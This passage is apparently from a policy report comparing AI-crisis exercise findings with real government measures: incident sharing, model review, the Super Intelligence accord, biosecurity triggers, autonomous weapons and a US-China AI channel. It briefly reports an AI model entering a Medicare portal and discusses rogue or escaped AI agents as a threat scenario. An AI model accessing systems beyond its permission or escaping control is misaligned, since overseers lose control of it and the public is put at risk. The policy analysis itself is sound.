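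The legal basis for sharing also became less secure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they pass threat information to the government. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. CSIS was still calling for a long-term renewal after Red Kraken. Company lawyers are unlikely to recommend voluntary disclosure if the protection for it may expire in a few weeks.

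The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a different approach to the same problem. It called for changes to CISA's general incident-response playbooks, including a requirement for agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI chiefs. It also proposed a separate centre where companies and government would share information about AI threats to critical infrastructure, and asked the Commerce Department to help include AI in the standards and equipment of response teams. These provisions resemble what the Reston participants and RAND's players wanted, but the plan does not attribute any of them to an exercise, and they could have come from wider concern about AI security.

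### Model review, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Players in the European exercises wanted governments to evaluate models without depending on the developer. The Action Plan gave part of that job to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to examine frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to review frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, tentatively attributes the order to the cybersecurity risks of the models themselves.

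A voluntary review gives officials information they would otherwise lack, and a careful developer has reason to cooperate. It helps less when a company wants to play down the danger, which is the case that worried the European players. Such a company can decline the review or withhold the version that performs worst.

On 29 September 2026 the president and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

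- monitoring of models during training and deployment, to catch dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and prevent unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes faults
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports

The emphasis on training is an improvement, because the harm at OpenAI and Anthropic began in tests rather than in products on sale. But companies still choose the controls, and the accord is voluntary and suggests only that making the commitments law may make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles, and that several states have gone further. Illinois requires safety audits, and California created a process in October for validating AI auditors.

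California's earlier law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Under that definition, OpenAI's entry into the Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, although officials most need to hear about small warnings of this kind.

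The US president announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, the group must also review existing laws and recommend responses to threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The force is the closest thing to a body that could turn exercise findings into American policy.

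Its membership suits some of that work better than the rest. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* lists Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office as the other members. They report to the president and his chief of staff, so they have the access that HHS lacked in 2019. But none of the four runs CISA, FEMA or the health department, which would handle most of the emergencies that exercise players have faced. The force is supposed to consult critical infrastructure providers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and they could explain what would fail first.

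The force's priorities may shape its report as much as its membership does. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), and he has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. The players in Two Moonshots were divided over whether falling behind China was the greater danger. The force already has a view on that question, so its report is more likely to adopt requests that wouldn't slow development, such as better attribution, than requests that would.

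The change of name could cause practical trouble. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the 29 September order that introduced the new term, applies to new documents but leaves old ones unchanged, and existing statutes still say "artificial intelligence". In Crimson Contagion, several names for the same vaccine confused people. An agency that revises its emergency plans should state whether the old and new terms cover the same systems.

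### Biosecurity rules and the people to apply them

The Munich players supported attaching safety conditions to grants, and the Action Plan's biosecurity section proposes a similar measure. It would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The plan called for enforcing this rule and creating a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

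A federal framework had set similar conditions for federally funded researchers in April 2024, before the Munich exercise. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the August deadline passed without a new version. Grant conditions also don't cover private buyers who take no federal money, which could include a fake startup like KILL-9. A rule covering all buyers would need legislation, and a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January, according to *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026).

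Even if an exercise leads Congress to create a new office, the office may not stay staffed. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, partly because nobody had been clearly in charge of the COVID-19 response. By mid-2025 the office had almost no staff, and Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned that July.

Panjabi also gives an example of the kind of agreed threshold that exercise players keep requesting. In 2023 the Situation Room told him that avian influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases. The rule prevented a false alarm and would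 have prompted rapid action if the data had pointed to such spread.

He argues that nobody has done the same for AI and biology, and that the accord leaves companies to decide when a risk has become serious enough to act. He proposes three triggers: a person without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert; somebody orders an AI-generated sequence of concern; or evidence emerges that AI has greatly reduced the need for hands-on experience. These are sensible triggers, but the measures he pairs with them, such as independent testing and ways to trace AI designs, are mostly ways to detect them. They still need a planned response like the one for Cambodia, where the trigger would have led to a presidential briefing and billions of dollars for vaccines.

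COVID-19 has changed surveillance, the Viral Uplift players' first choice, more than AI has. During the pandemic, American health authorities expanded wastewater monitoring and the testing of arriving travellers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026) still treated the pandemic as a stress test that had exposed failures in biological monitoring. The report proposes systems for continuous readiness and includes a section on how to fund and govern them, questions that a two-hour game cannot settle.

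### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt from this approval, including supervised ones that protect crewed ships from incoming missiles.

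The directive deals well with malfunctions. It requires realistic testing, and a system must stop or ask for instructions if it cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended. In RAND's game about China and Japan, however, the conflict widened because each side misread what the other was doing with its machines, which can happen even when every weapon works as intended. Officials who review one weapon at a time are unlikely to find that danger, but they could find it if the approval process included a two-sided wargame in which one team used the proposed weapon.

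Congress has added some oversight through the annual defence authorisation acts. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI, and to report to Congress at the end of January 2027. Nine months before the act for 2026 became law, Mitre testified to one of the Senate subcommittees that work on these acts and asked it to take AGI seriously. The timing is consistent with his testimony having influenced the text, but does not prove that it did.

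In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. The 2025 US defence act states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Russia was not part of that understanding.

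These commitments address only part of what Schneider and colleagues observed, because some teams gave the authority to retaliate to lower-ranking officers rather than to machines. A government could let an officer at a missile base decide to fire and still claim to have kept its promise to Xi or Biden, because the officer is human. Leaders who worry about losing contact with their forces also need command networks that can survive an attack, which a declaration cannot provide.

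### A line to Beijing

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI agents. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Another exchange is due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

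The agreement came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when both governments had an obvious reason to want one. RAND had published the players' request almost a year earlier, and officials may have read it, but no public document links the request to the channel.

The usefulness of the channel between Washington and Beijing will depend on details that the players also raised, such as whether officials on both sides know the subject before a crisis. Without that preparation, a warning can go unread, as happened in Australia with OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal. The two governments could test the channel by sending a fictional report of an escaped AI agent at an inconvenient hour and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can order a network offline.

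### Britain, Europe, Canada and NATO

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in independent evaluation. Its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023, although developers give it access voluntarily. The testing began well before the FlowGPT exercises, which the institute helped to organise, so the policy may have shaped the scenario rather than the reverse.

Britain has also begun to correct the weakness that Crimson Contagion exposed in the United States. In 2024, the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 recommended that the country hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publishing the findings within three months and an action plan within six. The government ran such an exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. The deadlines let outsiders see which corrections nobody is responsible for making, although they do not provide the money or authority to make them.

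The European Union has turned some of the same concerns into binding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to file a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for some other kinds of serious harm. EU governments also adopted a general blueprint for cyber crises in June 2025.

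These deadlines set when a company must inform a regulator. The German, Dutch and French players lacked a threshold for when a cabinet should declare an emergency, which the deadlines don't provide. A minister could build on the deadlines, for example by agreeing to convene the cabinet after a certain number of two-day reports in a week.

Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, four months before the workshop in Ottawa. A proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. The Privy Council Office, which helped run the workshop, has unusually direct access to ministers, but advice to the Canadian cabinet is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the workshop's discussion reached cabinet.

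NATO's members adopted principles for military AI in 2021 and updated their strategy in 2024. One principle is that people should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted something similar, but the principle covers the allies' own military systems and would not help with an agent running on someone else's computers.

### What players asked for and what exists

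In the table, "caused" means the responsible body credited an exercise for the measure. "Coincides" means a measure at least partly matches what players asked for, but there is no evidence that the responsible body credited an exercise. "Absent" means governments have announced no measure that does what players asked for. Most entries concern the United States because most of the exercises did.

| Request | What exists | Link to exercises |
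|---|---|---|
| A way for companies and government to share news of AI incidents | CISA's voluntary playbook | Caused |
| Independent evaluation of models | UK and US testing bodies; voluntary US review before release; external audits under the accord; EU duties on developers | Coincides |
| Thresholds for declaring an AI crisis | Deadlines for reporting incidents in California and the EU, but no agreed trigger for a national response | Absent |
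| Fast attribution, including tracing an agent to its owner | Ordinary investigation, which in July 2026 relied on the developer's own records | Absent |
| Biological surveillance | Monitoring that health agencies expanded during COVID-19 | Coincides |
| Backups for infrastructure that AI agents could disable | General emergency plans, but no announced programme for this danger | Absent |
| A channel to China | Agreed in September 2026 | Coincides |

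The only clear case of an exercise causing a change resembles Eligible Receiver more than Crimson Contagion. CISA ran the exercises and could write the remedy itself, with little money and no new law. Those conditions also explain why the result is modest. Backups for power, finance and hospitals would be far more expensive, and the owners of those systems are mostly private companies that took no part in RAND's games.

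The three missing measures differ in difficulty. Infrastructure backups need years of investment, and attribution needs technical research and access to developers' logs. Ministers could agree on a crisis threshold in an afternoon and revise it later, but they may hesitate because a published threshold would oblige them to act or explain why they had not.

The table may understate the influence of exercises. Serving officials have taken part in more than 50 runs of RAND's games, and some may have later drafted orders or advised negotiators without mentioning the games. Governments could show this influence by listing, in each new plan, the exercises whose findings it adopts and those whose findings it rejects. The Super Intelligence Force could start with its report in February.
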